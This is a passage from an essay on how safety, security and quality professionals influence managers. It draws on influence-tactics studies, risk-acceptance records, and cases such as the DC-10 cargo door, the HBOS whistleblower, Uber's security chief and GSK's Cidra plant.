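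Rae objects that safety staff use the same methods to defend practices that don't work. If someone shows that a routine check prevents no accidents, they answer that the law requires it or, if it doesn't, that removing the check would disrupt the whole system. Because they can always find another argument, they never have to change their minds. Rae suggests telling managers plainly when the evidence for a request is weak, so that they learn to pay attention when it is strong. An adviser who does this will lose some arguments but gain a reputation for honesty, which the man with the government report has put at risk.

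### Evidence, rules and favours

Madigan, Way and colleagues (2020), in *Influencing organizational decision-makers*, surveyed 385 safety professionals about the tactics they used and how well those tactics worked. Rational persuasion (giving reasons and evidence) and inspirational appeals (linking a request to the listener's values or hopes) were associated with greater influence. Legitimating (appealing to rules or higher authority) and exchange (offering a favour in return) were associated with less.

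In *How do safety professionals' influence managers within organizations?*, Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues (2021) then asked 30 experienced professionals in Australia and New Zealand for particular cases. The professionals described 35 successful attempts to influence managers and 32 that met resistance and failed. Rational persuasion was again the main tactic and the most effective, but a lot depended on how people used it. Madigan's summary for practitioners, *Tactics to influence*, reports that business cases and arguments from evidence were more common in the successful attempts than brief explanations or bare assertions.

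Most of the professionals said they planned their attempts to influence managers. They considered the manager's priorities and pressures, chose when to raise an issue, and learned about budgets and operations by visiting sites or joining committees outside safety. A safety manager who knows that a factory sets its equipment budget in September can ask for a machine guard in August, because a request made in October may have to wait a year.

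The interviews also make the survey's poor result for appeals to rules harder to interpret, because professionals mostly appealed to rules after a first attempt had failed. Suppose a safety officer makes 100 requests and gives good reasons for each, and managers accept 70. She then quotes the regulations for the other 30, and managers accept 12 of those. Reasons have worked 70% of the time and rules only 40%, but she tried the rules only on requests that managers had already refused, and they raised her total from 70 to 82. She could not tell from these figures how often the regulations would have worked if she had quoted them first.

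All of this evidence comes from safety professionals' accounts of themselves, and people like to think that they win by the strength of their arguments. Madigan, Way and Johnstone (2022) therefore included managers as well in *Differences between managers’ and safety professionals’ perceptions of upwards influence attempts*. The two groups agreed on many points, including that appeals to rules worked poorly, though the professionals thought that a wider range of tactics worked. Appeals to rules were among the two most common tactics in this study, yet two-thirds of the 30 professionals in the earlier interviews had not mentioned using them, so safety staff may quote the rules more often than they remember. The managers' answers are a useful check, but they also rely on memory, and few managers would want to admit giving in to a threat.

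### One flaw presented in two ways

In 1993 the management researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford used the term "issue selling" for how people below the top of a company get executives to notice a problem and see it a certain way. Executives have time for only a few problems, so the people who raise them compete for attention, and even a strong argument can fail if it comes at the wrong time. Employees who raise a problem have to choose which one to raise, how to describe it, when and where to bring it up, and whether to go alone or with others.

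Suppose a software company plans to launch an invoicing service on 1 June. In April, a security engineer discovers that any logged-in customer can read another customer's invoices by changing a number in the web address. She could write to the product manager that the service breaches section 7 of the company's access-control standard, which requires a repair within 30 days. But he already has a dozen breaches of various standards on his list, and none has caused trouble that he knows of, so he would ask for an exemption until after the launch.

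Or she could first find out what the launch depends on. The first customer will be a hospital chain, which will run its own security test in mid-May. She shows the flaw to the engineer who wrote the code and to the salesman who handles the hospitals. The three of them then go to the product manager before he sets the team's schedule for May. They tell him that the hospitals' testers will probably find the flaw, that fixing it then would delay the launch, and that the engineer thinks two people could fix it now in four days.

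The flaw is the same in both versions, but the product manager is much more likely to agree in the second because he hears about a consequence he already worries about, from people whose opinions he needs, when the repair is cheap.

The second version has its own weaknesses. If the hospitals have no test planned, the product manager will soon find out and take her next warning less seriously. This version also covers only the product about to launch, so if four older products have the same flaw, it gives nobody a reason to repair them. The company's standard applies to all five. She might do best to use the June launch to get the first product repaired and then the standard to get the other four repaired, which would fit Madigan's finding that appeals to rules work better as a follow-up.

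### When allies take the help and drop the helper

Managers can welcome a specialist's help and still exclude the specialist. In *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?*, Radaelli, Currie and Mantere studied quality managers in 12 Italian hospitals who were helping senior clinicians design integrated care pathways, which are plans for treatment across several departments. The researchers identified four combinations of tactics, two of which led to lasting influence.

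*Advice to organizational professionals*, a summary by the same researchers from the Journal of Management Studies, describes how simple generosity failed. Some quality managers offered to organise and transcribe the clinicians' meetings, which got them into the room, but the clinicians often treated them as subordinates. Clinicians were also eager to learn the quality managers' methods for cutting waste, but equally keen to keep them out of decisions about which waste to cut. The health physicists in Huising's study did gain influence through menial work, probably because collecting laboratory waste taught them where the hazards were, whereas a minute-taker learns only what people choose to say in front of him.

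The quality managers who gained lasting influence first learned about strategy from executives and about clinical practice from clinicians. Combined with what they knew about running operations, this gave them knowledge that both groups wanted but could not reproduce. Some shared it freely and acted as go-betweens for departments that were reluctant to work together. Hospitals asked these "integrators" to do the same in other fields, such as clinical safety. Other managers kept their methods obscure and presented themselves as internal consultants, which gave them a secure but narrower position.

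Keeping methods obscure seems a poor choice for safety staff, even if it protects their jobs. Nobody can check a risk assessment if its author will not explain it, and a consultant mostly sees the problems that clients choose to bring. However, the hospital study is about the quality managers' standing and does not show which group did more for patients.

### Security champions

Software companies sometimes recruit allies from the product teams. These allies, called security champions, are engineers who stay in their product team but work on the security team's behalf, usually for a few hours a week. A champion might hear at a planning meeting that a new feature will store passport numbers, and call the security team before anyone has written the code.

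Security champions are attractive partly because they add staff time. If eight security engineers have to cover 80 product teams, each is responsible for ten. If every product team has a champion who spends half a day a week on security, that adds 40 days of work a week, the equivalent of eight more full-time people. The product teams also already know their champions, who therefore don't have to hurry to earn trust before the first conflict.

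The evidence that champions make software safer is thin. The Building Security In Maturity Model, a long-running survey of how companies secure their software, has tended to find networks of champions in the firms that score highest. But the score counts the security activities a firm carries out, and setting up such a network is one of them. Firms with large security budgets can also afford both champions and the other activities that raise the score.

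DiBenigno's work suggests what could go wrong. A champion spends nearly all her time with the product team, and the product manager usually decides her pay and promotion. In the week before a launch, when the security work matters most, she is likely to lose her half-day for it. Regular meetings with the security team and the other champions would give her some of the anchoring that the Army professionals got from their clinic. Giving the security team a say in her appraisal would also help, since otherwise the time she spends on security can count against her.

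### Close enough to know, too close to object

Any of these alliances can lead to capture, usually without a bribe or a threat. A reviewer who has worked with a product team for two years might let it postpone one test until after the launch because the team has always kept its promises, and then let it postpone two the next time. She likes the team, knows how hard they work, and finds each request reasonable compared with the last. DiBenigno saw this danger among mental health professionals who were fully embedded in brigades. They knew their commanders well, but they were at high risk of losing sight of their own goals because they had no colleagues around who shared those goals.

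In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes asked whether chief risk officers were compliance champions, who make sure the bank satisfies its regulators, or business partners, who help make its decisions. She studied 15 large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the credit crisis. She argues that a risk officer who leans too heavily on regulation may lose credibility as an adviser, while one who concentrates on advice may police the bank less effectively.

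Keeping a distance also has a drawback, because an officer who stays away from the business knows only what it reports to him. Eight of the 15 risk officers were highly involved in their banks' strategic decisions. Four of these eight were sceptical about measurement, like the risk staff at Goethebank, and gathered information through frequent trips into what Mikes calls the "bowels of the organization". Some officers complained that large compliance projects produced a bureaucracy that stopped them from doing their real job.

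Mikes wrote during the crisis and could not say whether the banks with closer risk officers lost less money, so her study leaves open the choice between distance and closeness. The Army evidence suggests that staff can get some of both by working with the same line managers for a long time while keeping their desk, boss and closest colleagues in their own department.

A safety department can also check for capture by asking a second reviewer, who has never met the team, to look at the same requests. Suppose the first reviewer approves 95% of a team's requests to postpone tests and the second would approve only 80%. The difference doesn't prove capture, because the first reviewer may know things about the team that justify her trust, but she should be able to say what they are. Moving reviewers to new teams every year would prevent capture more reliably, but the department would lose the knowledge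 and goodwill they had built up.

### When the sponsor leaves

An alliance with one powerful manager may last only as long as that manager stays. If site managers cooperate with a safety manager because the regional director listens to her, they all lose that reason when the director leaves. The new director has not lived through the accident that convinced the old one. If the old director left after losing an argument about costs, the new one may see the safety programme as part of the cost problem. Even a high rank gives limited protection, as some banks have dismissed senior risk officers.

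Arrangements that don't depend on one person last longer. When a new commander arrives at an Army unit with an assigned mental health professional, the clinic does not have to persuade him to accept one. The professional still has to win his trust, again in a short time, but she already has a reason to visit him. Hydro One's risk team kept its influence after its chief risk officer retired. By then, managers across the company were used to the team's workshops.

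A safety team can prepare for its sponsor's departure by getting to know his most likely successors, and by offering the new manager something useful before asking for anything. It also needs to know which of the sponsor's promises will still hold after he leaves. If he agreed only in conversation to repair the invoicing flaw in the four older products, his successor can truthfully say that nobody told him about the agreement.

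## Written warnings and signed acceptance of risk

Safety staff often try to get warnings and decisions in writing, because a manager who agrees to something in writing can't easily deny it later, and a successor can look it up. They do this to inform whoever is about to decide, to make a named person responsible for the decision, and to have evidence if something goes wrong.

A written warning can inform people, make someone responsible for the risk, or provide evidence later, but a document that does one of these may fail at the others. An email to 30 people informs all of them but makes nobody responsible. A manager who signs a 60-page report becomes responsible even if he has read none of it. It is reasonable for staff to protect themselves by writing mainly to create evidence, but that evidence is useful only after an accident.

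### A risk acceptance, step by step

A risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named manager to proceed despite a stated risk. Companies use it for problems that they can't or won't fix at once, and the details vary. Suppose that one of the four older products with the invoicing flaw is a service for business expenses. The entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
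| Finding | Any logged-in customer can open another customer's receipts by changing a number in the web address. We confirmed this on 12 May with two test accounts. |
| Severity | High. About 3,000 companies use the service, and some of the receipts are medical bills. |
| Proposed remedy | Check on every request that the receipt belongs to the customer. This would take two engineers three weeks. |
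| Owner | The head of the expenses service, who controls its staff and budget. |
| Decision and signature | Accept the risk for now, because both engineers are working on the June launch. Until the repair, alert the security team when one account opens more than 100 receipts in an hour. Signed on 20 May. |
| Expiry date | 31 August. |
| Escalation | After 31 August, only the head of the division can extend the acceptance. If she does not sign, the service takes no new customers until the engineers finish the repair. |

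A written warning can be accurate but too vague to inform the person signing it. For example, a manager could sign a finding of "weak access controls" without learning that strangers can read medical bills. People may also bargain over the severity rating. If "high" requires a more senior signature than "medium", the manager has a reason to argue for "medium", and an engineer who needs the manager's help next month has a reason to agree.

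Managers are likely to refuse a remedy that costs too much, so it helps to also offer a cheaper one, such as the alert. But they may then adopt the cheaper remedy and forget the other.

The risk committees of HBOS, the British bank that the government had to rescue in 2008, noted in their minutes that poor data was spoiling their reports. But the official investigators, whose report the Bank of England published, found no sign in those minutes that a committee had made a particular person responsible for the problem or set a deadline for fixing it.

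A signature is weak evidence that a manager considered the risks if they signed 30 entries in the ten minutes before a launch. The signature may also come from someone who can't get the problem fixed. A junior product manager can accept a risk in an expenses service, for example, but can't take engineers off a launch to fix it. If the security team signs, responsibility for the risk falls to people who can't repair the product at all.

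Expiry dates fail when renewal is automatic. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance of being exploited in any three months. A manager who renews the acceptance every quarter for three years has accepted a 22% chance (1 − 0.98¹²), which he might well have refused if asked to accept all three years at the start. Similarly, when HBOS's corporate lending to a sector of the economy reached or exceeded its limit, the bank typically raised the limit without much thought for the extra risk.

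Escalation depends on someone senior noticing how long a problem has lasted. In 2007, HBOS's internal auditors rated a project "red" for eight months in a row. The project was meant to bring the bank's risk models up to new international standards, and senior management considered it very important. Yet according to the Bank of England report, the audit committee's minutes contained no real adverse comment, and a reader could tell how long the rating had lasted only by checking earlier minutes.

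Even a perfect entry describes only one risk, so somebody has to assess the entries together. At HBOS, a group-wide risk committee could have done this for the bank's divisions, but it met only once, in January 2005.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The best-known written warning in aviation, about the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, had no owner, expiry date or signature. The DC-10 was a large airliner that entered service in 1971. Convair, a division of General Dynamics, built its fuselage and cargo doors as a subcontractor.

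The rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against the latches. According to an FAA account of the design, a motor turned hooks around fixed spools, and a ground worker then pulled down a handle, which moved locking pins into place and closed a small vent door. If the hooks had not turned far enough, the handle was supposed to stay up and the vent to stay open, which would stop the aircraft from building up dangerous pressure. But a strong push could bend a rod inside the mechanism, so that the handle went down and the vent closed although the door was not locked.

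On 12 June 1972 the cargo door came off an American Airlines DC-10 at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above broke part of the floor, damaging control cables that ran beneath it. The pilots steered by varying engine thrust and landed with all 67 people on board alive. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, FAA inspectors knew that a cargo door had also blown off during certification tests in 1970.

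The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order repairs, wrote to the head of the FAA within a month. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) called for a lock that nobody could close unless the pins were in place, and for a way to protect the floor if the hold lost pressure.

FAA staff had already prepared an airworthiness directive, a legal order requiring airlines to make a repair, but the agency did not issue it. Instead, the head of the FAA, John Shaffer, agreed to McDonnell Douglas's proposal to handle the repair through service bulletins, which are a manufacturer's instructions to airlines. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia entry, describes this as a "gentleman's agreement" that avoided harmful publicity. A directive would have helped Lockheed, which sold a competing airliner, and the FAA then had a duty to promote aviation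 as well as keep it safe.

On 27 June, Convair's director of product engineering, Dan Applegate, wrote a memo to his boss. He argued that the door had become steadily less safe since the programme began, and that the 1970 tests had shown what a sudden loss of pressure in the hold could do. He thought doors would inevitably come open in the next 20 years. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes his prediction: "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane." He wanted a better door and, above all, a stronger floor, which would have meant taking the aircraft out of service.

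The boss was J. B. Hurt, who managed Convair's work on the DC-10. He and his colleagues did not reject the engineering argument, but they worried that if Convair proposed a redesign, McDonnell Douglas might hold it responsible for the cost. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that Convair's managers decided it was not their responsibility to tell McDonnell Douglas. MiGFlug says the memo never reached the manufacturer, though other accounts differ.

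A company could choose silence because it expects speaking up to cost more. Suppose that speaking up would cost Convair $10 million for certain, while silence would leave a 10% chance of a crash for which it would have to pay $50 million. Silence would then cost $5 million on average, half as much. This calculation would count harm to passengers only as the damages Convair expected to pay.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London with extra passengers because of a strike at British Airways. About ten minutes after take-off, the rear cargo door came off. The cabin floor carried more weight than that of the aircraft over Windsor and collapsed further, so the pilots could no longer operate the controls in the tail. The aircraft crashed into a forest 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

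One of the bulletins called for a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle down. Investigators found no plate on the door, although McDonnell Douglas's records listed the work as complete. The FAA account doesn't settle whether a directive would have prevented the crash, because anyone who checked them would have concluded that the aircraft was safe. Four days after the crash, the FAA ordered all DC-10 operators to do the work described in bulletins that McDonnell Douglas had issued after Windsor.

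Applegate's memo failed for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. Hurt could not change the aircraft without McDonnell Douglas, and his company stood to lose money by asking. He had no deadline to answer the memo, and the DC-10s would keep flying if he never did. A cheaper repair was also under way, so anyone who wanted to could believe the problem was under control.

Sending the memo to someone more powerful might not have been enough. The NTSB wrote to the one official who could order the repair, and he left it to the manufacturer. The memo was useful only as evidence, when lawyers found it after the crash.

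### Paul Moore at HBOS

Applegate's warning stayed inside his company, but Paul Moore took his to a regulator. Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a fast-growing bank formed from two older ones in 2001. According to his account in the 2009 news report *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*, he had told the bank that it was "going too fast" and that its aggressive sales and lending endangered both customers and financial stability.

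On 8 November 2004, HBOS told Moore that he would leave as part of a restructuring. He then went to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks. He criticised the bank's overall control of risk, but his main complaint was that the new group risk director, whose background was in sales, was not fit for the post.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA, 2009) later said that it had responded to the complaint by holding back its approval of the new director while the accounting firm KPMG carried out a review for HBOS's audit committee. KPMG spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people, including Moore and the chief executive, Sir James Crosby. KPMG did not believe the evidence showed that the director was unfit, and it found no evidence that the bank had dismissed Moore for doing his job too robustly. The FSA then approved the director.

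KPMG did not examine the bank's wider control of risk, which the FSA was following up separately after an earlier review by PwC. But Moore's complaint had become a question about one person's suitability, which KPMG could settle with interviews. His broader charge, that the bank was taking too much risk, mattered far more but was much harder to test.

Moore also told a parliamentary commission in October 2012 that KPMG could not have been an independent reviewer because it was the bank's own auditor, the Sunday Herald reported. He said he had written a rebuttal but that the FSA never asked him to respond to the report in person. KPMG stood by its work. Crosby denied firing Moore for challenging the bank and said the restructuring had made his post redundant, according to The Herald. *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) argues instead that the bank's management ignored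 a warning and "shot the messenger".

After the rescue, Moore gave his account to a parliamentary committee in February 2009. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned from that post. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published its report on the bank, with extracts in UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management and the Board”* (2013). The commission estimated that bad corporate loans had cost about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011, a fifth of the corporate division's loan book. It called the risk function a "cardinal area of weakness", described its weaknesses as "a matter of design, not accident", and blamed Crosby, his successor and the chairman for them.

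The commission also criticised the FSA for taking too much comfort from reports by third parties whose interests differed from its own. It found that the group risk directors were "fatally weakened" (quoted in Bright Law's *Case study*), partly because they were inexperienced and partly because they knew their next promotion would come from elsewhere in the bank. The commission's chairman praised Moore as a valuable whistleblower, but its conclusions dealt with the design of the risk function and did not settle why Moore lost his job.

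The collapse supports Moore's general warning about growth, though his warning was much less exact than Applegate's. The largest losses came from corporate loans, foreign lending and the bank's own investments, whereas the main job of a head of regulatory risk is to make sure the bank follows the rules. A specific request, such as a cap on corporate lending growth, would have been harder to turn into a dispute about personalities. It might still have failed. In June 2006 the FSA itself told HBOS in writing that its growth strategy posed risks to the whole group, and the commission later concluded that the FSA had not followed through.

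### When a record can put its author in court

HBOS survived for nearly four years after Moore's complaint, and nobody prosecuted him or his bosses over what they had written. Security chiefs in the United States have more reason to worry about what they put in writing.

Joseph Sullivan became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, had already begun investigating Uber's data security after a 2014 breach. *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (Judge McKeown, 2025) describes how hackers got in by a similar route in October 2016 and downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and some colleagues tracked them down, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as security research.

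Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel about the breach. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. He falsely told the chief executive who arrived in 2017 that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive learned the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024) calls the case the first criminal prosecution of a corporate official for his handling of a hack. He received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November.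 MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026) reported in June that he was still trying to get the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The court also rejected the idea that Uber could make the hackers' access lawful by authorising it afterwards. Similarly, a risk acceptance records a manager's decision but cannot make an unlawful product lawful.

Sullivan's case gives honest security staff little reason to put less in writing, because he got into trouble for hiding a breach and approving false statements. If he had sent the general counsel a memo in October 2016 reporting the theft and recommending that Uber tell the FTC, it would have helped his defence.

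The case against SolarWinds was more worrying for people who write frank reports. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks, and in 2020 attackers used its products to get into its customers' systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors, sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. Its evidence included internal presentations and messages in which employees described weaknesses more bluntly than the company did in public.

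A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let a narrow fraud claim against Brown continue, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped it on 20 November 2025. In its announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency cited only its discretion and warned that the decision did not necessarily reflect its general position. SolarWinds thought the outcome should ease CISOs' fears, according to Particle.news' *SEC Drops SolarWinds Case Over Sunburst Disclosures*. It may do so only partly, since Brown spent two years as a defendant and another commission could bring a similar case.

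If a company's engineers are franker in private than the company is in public, it can fix the mismatch by making its public claims more modest or by getting its engineers to write less. Getting them to write less is easier, and nobody outside the company will notice.

### Do records protect staff or silence them?

People who favour written records argue that the records force managers to decide. A product manager who accepted a problem without discussion in a meeting may hesitate to sign a sentence saying that customers can read each other's medical bills until 31 August, and may find the two engineers after all. The entry also protects the security engineer, because if someone steals the receipts in July, the manager can't claim that she never told him.

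The opposing view is that people will stop writing warnings down if they expect a lawyer to read them. The security engineer phones the manager instead, or writes that the expenses service has "opportunities for improvement". Her successor then finds nothing useful in the file. Convair's experience would have taught other companies that written warnings are a legal risk, because the most damaging document in the DC-10 lawsuits was written by the engineer who had tried to prevent the crash.

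Fear of blame can also make people write too many warnings. Suppose that five of a security team's 100 findings are serious. If the team rates ten findings "high", including those five, half of its high ratings are right. If it rates 80 "high" so that nobody can blame it for missing one, only one in 16 is right. Managers will soon stop reading the warnings, even though the team can prove it gave them.

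The Uber and SolarWinds cases cannot show how often any of this happens, because they reveal what a few people wrote but not what others decided to leave out. Both views are probably right about different documents. An unanswered warning is dangerous for a company, as Applegate's was, so its lawyers have good reason to dislike it. An entry that also includes the manager's reasons, a temporary precaution and a repair date is much easier to defend in court, even if the decision turns out badly. Companies that worry about disclosure would do better to require an answer to each warning than to discourage warnings.

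### Records that changed a decision before harm

Internal warnings such as the report on falsified data at the drug maker Ranbaxy and the complaints of Boeing's engineers became famous because of what went wrong, while records that helped prevent harm seldom get the same attention.

Earlier examples include the risk scores Hydro One used to divide its budget and the business plans that changed after Magic Toys' scenario sessions. Moore's complaint also had a small effect, delaying the approval of one appointment by a few months.

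A clearer case involves the same kind of fault that destroyed the Turkish DC-10. In June 2003 the FAA issued a directive about some Boeing 767s whose insulation blankets could block the flow of air if the hold suddenly lost pressure. The floor might then have given way and damaged the control cables. The FAA ordered airlines to install new blankets, a change that affected about 739 aircraft worldwide. Its account mentions no 767 accident from this cause, though nobody can prove that one would have happened without the change. The FAA also knew about the DC-10 crash near Paris 29 years earlier, so its warning was still partly based on a disaster.

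The power to issue such orders is not enough if the agency uses it slowly. In 1987 a cargo door opened on a Pan Am Boeing 747. In February 1989 a door came off a United Airlines 747 after the plane left Honolulu, and nine passengers were lost at sea. The NTSB listed the failure of Boeing and the FAA to act promptly after the Pan Am incident among the causes.

Applegate understood the DC-10 at least as well as the FAA understood the 767. The main difference was that Hurt could ignore Applegate's memo and the DC-10s would still fly, while an airline that ignored the 767 directive would be breaking the law whenever it flew an affected aircraft. The directive also went to companies that could do the repair, and it specified which part to replace. Even with a directive, somebody has to check the aircraft as well as the paperwork, as the missing support plate showed.

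A safety team can copy most of this without any special authority. It can describe the fault exactly, find the manager who controls the money, propose a repair and set a date. The last line of the expenses entry is harder to copy. It stops the service from taking new customers after 31 August unless the head of the division signs, and the security engineer needs someone with power over the service to enforce it.

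## Controlling a step that cannot be skipped: drug quality units

Drug manufacturers work under a rule much like the one in the last line of the expenses entry, but theirs is legally binding. A finished batch stays in the warehouse until the quality unit approves it, so a production manager who wants to ship it has to satisfy the unit first.

### The American rule

In the US, section 211.22 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit. The current eCFR text, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, gives the unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished materials and finished drugs. The unit can also review production records to check that any errors were fully investigated. It approves or rejects any procedure that affects a drug's strength or purity, so it also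 has a say in how the plant works. It is responsible for approving drugs made by contractors too.

Under US law, a drug is "adulterated" if the plant did not follow good manufacturing practice when making it, even if the tablets have no defects. Selling an adulterated drug is a crime whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Section 211.22 does not specify who appoints the head of the quality unit, whom that person reports to or who sets their pay. Another section requires an adequate number of qualified staff but gives no figure. A quality unit can therefore have full legal authority while its head depends on the plant manager for a bonus.

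### Europe's named signer

In the European Union, a named individual, called a Qualified Person, must certify each batch of a drug before the company can sell it. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, who needs a suitable scientific degree and practical experience. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects the job.

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU manufacturing guide, explains how certification works. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the Qualified Person who signs the certification ensures that every batch complies with national law, the terms of the drug's approval, and good manufacturing practice.

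Nobody could check all of this alone. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, a trade summary, lists a few duties the Qualified Person must see to personally and 21 others that colleagues may carry out, such as making sure the starting materials are acceptable and the company knows where they came from. The Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality system for these 21 duties, but needs continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded".

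A named signer, such as the Qualified Person in the European system, has more to lose than a department does, and a manager can't easily find someone else more willing to sign. But a manager who wants a doubtful batch released also knows exactly whom to pressure. The Qualified Person is often an employee of the manufacturer, in which case the company still has control over the signer's career.

### One batch from record to rejection

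Suppose a plant makes a batch of one million tablets, which it will sell for $400,000. Each tablet should contain 50 mg of the active ingredient, so the batch needs 50 kg. The operators write down every step in a 200-page production record. According to the record, they weighed out two drums of 25 kg each.

The laboratory tests a sample of tablets that should contain between 95% and 105% of the 50 mg on the label, and the result is 94%. The chemists first look for a mistake of their own, such as an analyst using the wrong flask. If they could prove one, they could explain it in writing, discard the result and test again, but they find none.

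A plant that allowed testing to continue until a sample passed could release almost any batch that was slightly too weak. Suppose a batch's true strength is 94%, the minimum is 95%, and measurement error has a standard deviation of one percentage point. One test then has about a 16% chance of reading 95% or more, but six tests have about a 65% chance of producing at least one such reading (1 − 0.84⁶).

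Instead, the quality unit investigates production. The investigator finds nothing odd in the record, but the warehouse holds 3 kg more of the active ingredient than the stock list shows. The scale in the weighing room reads 25 kg when a drum holds only 23.5 kg, so the batch contains 47 kg of the ingredient, or 94% of what it should. This deviation, or departure from the written process, happened because the plant had missed the date for calibrating the scale.

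The quality unit rejects the batch, and the plant destroys it. Two other batches were weighed on the same scale that week, so the quality unit holds them until it knows what is in them. It also approves a new procedure that requires operators to check the scale every morning with a known weight.

Some faults would get past any reasonable test. If 100 tablets of another drug have fallen into the batch, a test of 30 tablets has only about a 0.3% chance of including one. The quality unit has to find a mix-up like this through the records, for example by noticing that nobody signed for cleaning a drum. It therefore has to read 200 pages of records even after the laboratory has passed the tablets.

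### What a delay costs

Suppose the plant makes ten of these batches a week, and the quality unit takes two weeks to release each one. Twenty batches, worth $8 million, are waiting at any time. If investigations add a week, the figure rises to $12 million. At 10% interest, the extra $4 million costs the company $400,000 a year. But the warehouse may have room for only 30 batches. Once it is full, the plant has to stop, and the company loses $4 million in sales for every week of lost production.

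The production manager now has good reason to have the scale calibrated on time. Calibration might take a technician an hour, while missing it has cost him a $400,000 batch and delayed two more. He may well do this without the quality unit asking, because he expects its staff to check.

In Hickson's terms, the quality unit is both central and hard to replace. It also makes the production manager face the consequences of a rare danger sooner. A weak tablet might harm a patient years later without anyone tracing the harm to the scale, but a missing signature causes trouble for the manager this week.

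The same costs also give managers a strong reason to look for a way round the quality unit.

### GlaxoSmithKline's plant at Cidra

Cheryl Eckard was a manager in the global quality department of the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Her lawsuit, *United States ex rel. Eckard v. GSK, Third Amended Complaint* (2008), describes the company's plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico. GSK settled, so no trial tested her allegations, but a GSK subsidiary later agreed to plead guilty over several of the same faults.

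In July 2002 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the plant a warning letter. It also told GSK that it would not approve two new drugs made there, including the diabetes drug Avandamet, until it was satisfied with the company's response and had reinspected the plant. The next month GSK put Eckard in charge of a team of more than 100 people to get the plant ready.

She asked the plant's quality assurance manager about any problems the FDA had missed, and got the answer at a meeting on 14 August. The plant had 283 investigations into production faults that had passed their 30-day deadline. More than 20,000 pieces of equipment urgently needed calibration. At least seven times that year, customers had complained of finding different kinds of tablets in the same bottle. The plant had told the FDA that these mix-ups could not have happened on its premises, although its own staff had recorded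 nine similar ones.

Eckard phoned GSK's vice president for quality in North America straight after the meeting, and the head of global quality the next day. She recommended that GSK stop all shipments from Cidra, stop production for two weeks to investigate, and tell the FDA about the mix-ups. In September she also spoke to the head of manufacturing for North America. She had no authority to order any of these steps, and the people with that authority decided against them.

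According to Eckard's complaint, the plant made $5.5 billion worth of GSK's products. If that was a year's output, a two-week stop would have held up about $210 million of it. The stop might also have delayed both new drugs. The FDA approved Avandamet in October, and the complaint alleges that GSK then disbanded the repair teams and that managers went back to maximising output.

By then, the plant's own managers had taken over the repair programme, and a production director was leading it. In February 2003 Eckard concluded that he had been giving her false progress reports. At about the same time, the plant made him its director of quality.

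On 2 April 2003 she sent seven managers a detailed memo on the plant's most serious risks, and none replied. She had volunteered for redundancy in March and then changed her mind, but in May GSK told her she was being made redundant and had no choice. She tried to speak to the chief executive, who declined, and then went to the compliance department, which she decided had no power inside the company. That August she called the FDA. She later sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

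In October 2010 the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million* announced that the GSK subsidiary had agreed to plead guilty to selling adulterated drugs made between 2001 and 2005 at the Cidra plant, which had since closed. Prosecutors alleged that the subsidiary had failed to keep two medicines free of contamination, that some antidepressant tablets had split so that part of them had no effect, and that some Avandamet tablets might contain too much or too little of the active ingredient. They also cited the mix-ups. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $600 million in a civil settlement, of which Eckard received about $96 million.

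Jaensch and Fleder (2010) wrote on an FDA law blog that manufacturing faults a company discusses with the FDA are usually "no big deal". They thought a dismissed employee's lawsuit made this case different. If they are right, the settlement is a poor guide to what other plants with similar faults might pay.

The plant's own quality unit already had the legal authority to do much of what Eckard recommended. It could have refused to approve batches while investigations that affected them were open, though it could not have directed the whole company. Whether or not the unit approved the drugs that went out, its authority under section 211.22 did not protect patients.

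### Ranbaxy

Cidra's managers had fairly accurate reports of what was wrong. At Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs, some of the data was invented.

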